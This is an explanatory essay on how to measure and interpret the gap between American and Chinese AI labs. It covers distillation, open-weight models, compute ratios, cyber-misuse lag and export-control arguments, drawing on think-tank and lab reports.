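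China may slow less than the copying case implies, because American labs can't take back results that are already known. Epoch AI describes a "four minute mile" effect, in which one lab's breakthrough convinces others that something is possible and worth the effort. An American slowdown would give Chinese labs fewer new breakthroughs to imitate, but they could keep developing the ideas behind o1 and its successors.

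Open-weight models would also remain available. Chinese labs can keep training on the outputs of Kimi K3 or GLM-5.3, whatever American companies do. That would help weaker labs catch up with the best Chinese lab more than it would help that lab move ahead.

American companies can only partly block distillation. In *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, Fedasiuk (2026) points out that anyone who can see a model's answers, including a legitimate customer, can turn them into training data. Fedasiuk expects that stopping Chinese distillation campaigns would "slow, not stop" Chinese progress, and credits DeepSeek and Moonshot with important research of their own. Chinese labs would thus clearly keep advancing without distillation, and the United States would eventually lose its lead if it halted AI development completely.

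American companies could also release new models more slowly without slowing their internal research as much. That would give Chinese labs fewer new models to distill while preserving more of the lead, as mtslive suggests. But it would do less to address the danger that most worries Amodei, that companies use AI to build better AI faster than anyone can understand or control it.

### Which gap matters for which decision

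Policymakers worried about misuse should look at public models, especially ones that anyone can download, because those are what criminals and hostile states can get. For hacking, the lag is roughly the time defenders have to prepare. GLM-5.3 could build complete attacks about five months after Mythos Preview, and in the meantime defenders could use Mythos Preview to find flaws. Anthropic reports that Firefox's developers, using the model, fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. A growing American lead would not make GLM-5.3 less dangerous to a company that hadn't fixed its software.

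The internal models and the computing power to run them matter more for AI research. Parrack estimates that a leading American lab has about 3.5 times the computing power of its Chinese counterpart. This advantage may make the American lab only 1.9 times as fast at equal capability, because adding researchers in parallel doesn't speed up research proportionally. The American lab could match the Chinese lab's research effort with less than a third of its own computing power and use the rest for safety or customers. Epoch AI expects AI's growing role in research to favor labs with more computing power, which could widen the capability gap even if the ratio of computing power stayed the same.

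Estimates of that ratio also vary. Parrack puts the national advantage at nine to one and Wang at about seven to one. War on the Rocks gives the United States roughly three-quarters of the world's high-end AI computing power and China 15%, or about five to one. National totals can also mislead, because China might pool its chips in one project while American companies kept theirs separate, an objection Parrack considers.

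Military advantage also depends on computing power, on how quickly armed forces put models to use, and on whether the contest has an end. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* describes a belief among strategic planners that the first country to reach artificial general intelligence will dominate for a century. If they are right, even a lead of a few weeks could be decisive. Anthropic instead expects a contest with no finish line, in which adoption at home and sales abroad also count. In that case, losing a month matters much less.

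Companies choosing between models compare prices and results on their own work, and those choices shape market share. *Who's Afraid of Chinese Models?* (Thompson, 2026) argues that the relevant price is the cost of a right answer, not of a token. Kimi K3 costs $15 per million output tokens and GPT-5.6 Sol costs $30, so Kimi K3's output costs more if it needs over twice as many tokens for the same work. Thompson reports that it uses significantly more. *Are the US' AI models better than China's?* (Wu, 2026) suggests that cheap, good-enough models could spread the way Chinese air conditioners have, but that much of the value of an open-weight model goes to whoever adapts it, which may not be a Chinese company.

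### How policy writers have used the confounds

After Kimi K3's release, Chow (2026) wrote in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* that the American lead had seemingly shrunk from months to weeks. Measured by the ECI, the lead was more than four months even on release day. Chow described Washington as divided over access to American models, the use of Chinese models at home, and the promotion of American AI abroad. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, Chris McGuire used outside testing directly in the policy debate by contrasting Moonshot's claim of near-parity with the joint British and American assessment.

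Distillation has had more influence on policy proposals than any of the measurement confounds. In July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions against Chinese labs that had built their models on "theft". *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, presents distillation as a national security threat and part of China's effort to overcome chip controls. War on the Rocks concedes that measuring distillation's share of Chinese progress would be complex, but argues that other factors alone can't make up for China's lack of chips. That doesn't show that distillation makes up the rest of the shortfall, especially as Epoch AI doubts that distillation could offset a tenfold disadvantage either.

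In 2025, critics cited DeepSeek's success as evidence that US export controls were failing. Anthropic replies that Chinese labs stay close because they smuggle chips and distill American models, so Washington should close the loopholes. The explanation is plausible, but with it supporters could cite a large gap as evidence that the controls work while treating a small one as a reason to tighten them. A fairer test would be whether Chinese labs keep pace after losing much of their access to both chips and the outputs of American models.

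Astral Codex Ten supports export controls for a different reason. It cites projections that the United States would add 10 times as much computing power as China in 2026 if smuggling continued, but only about twice as much if Washington allowed large chip sales. By the blog's conversion of computing power into time, that drop would shorten the US lead by 8 to 17 months, compared with days for the safety rules. The projections cover only new computing power, so the full effect would take time. Even so, the comparison is awkward for people who oppose safety rules because of China but favor selling it chips, as the blog says David Sacks does.

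Others have used the uncertainty to argue for restraint. In *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, Sokhansanj (2026) wrote that nobody knew how much distillation contributed and that he wanted CAISI to study it before Congress adopted stronger measures. He cited DeepSeek, which had built one of China's best models though it accounted for few of the exchanges Anthropic had counted by then.

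Sokhansanj also doubted that distillation amounted to theft of trade secrets, partly because he saw no evidence that distillers were obtaining models' full hidden reasoning. That argument looked weaker three months later, when Anthropic reported that its safeguards had sharply reduced how much of this reasoning distillers collected. They must therefore have been getting some of it.

Sokhansanj and Fedasiuk nevertheless agree that the government should act against fake accounts and other fraudulent access but leave distillation itself legal. This policy doesn't depend on how much time distillation saves Chinese labs, because fraud is wrong either way. Sokhansanj would consider going further only if a study showed that distillation spreads dangerous capabilities.
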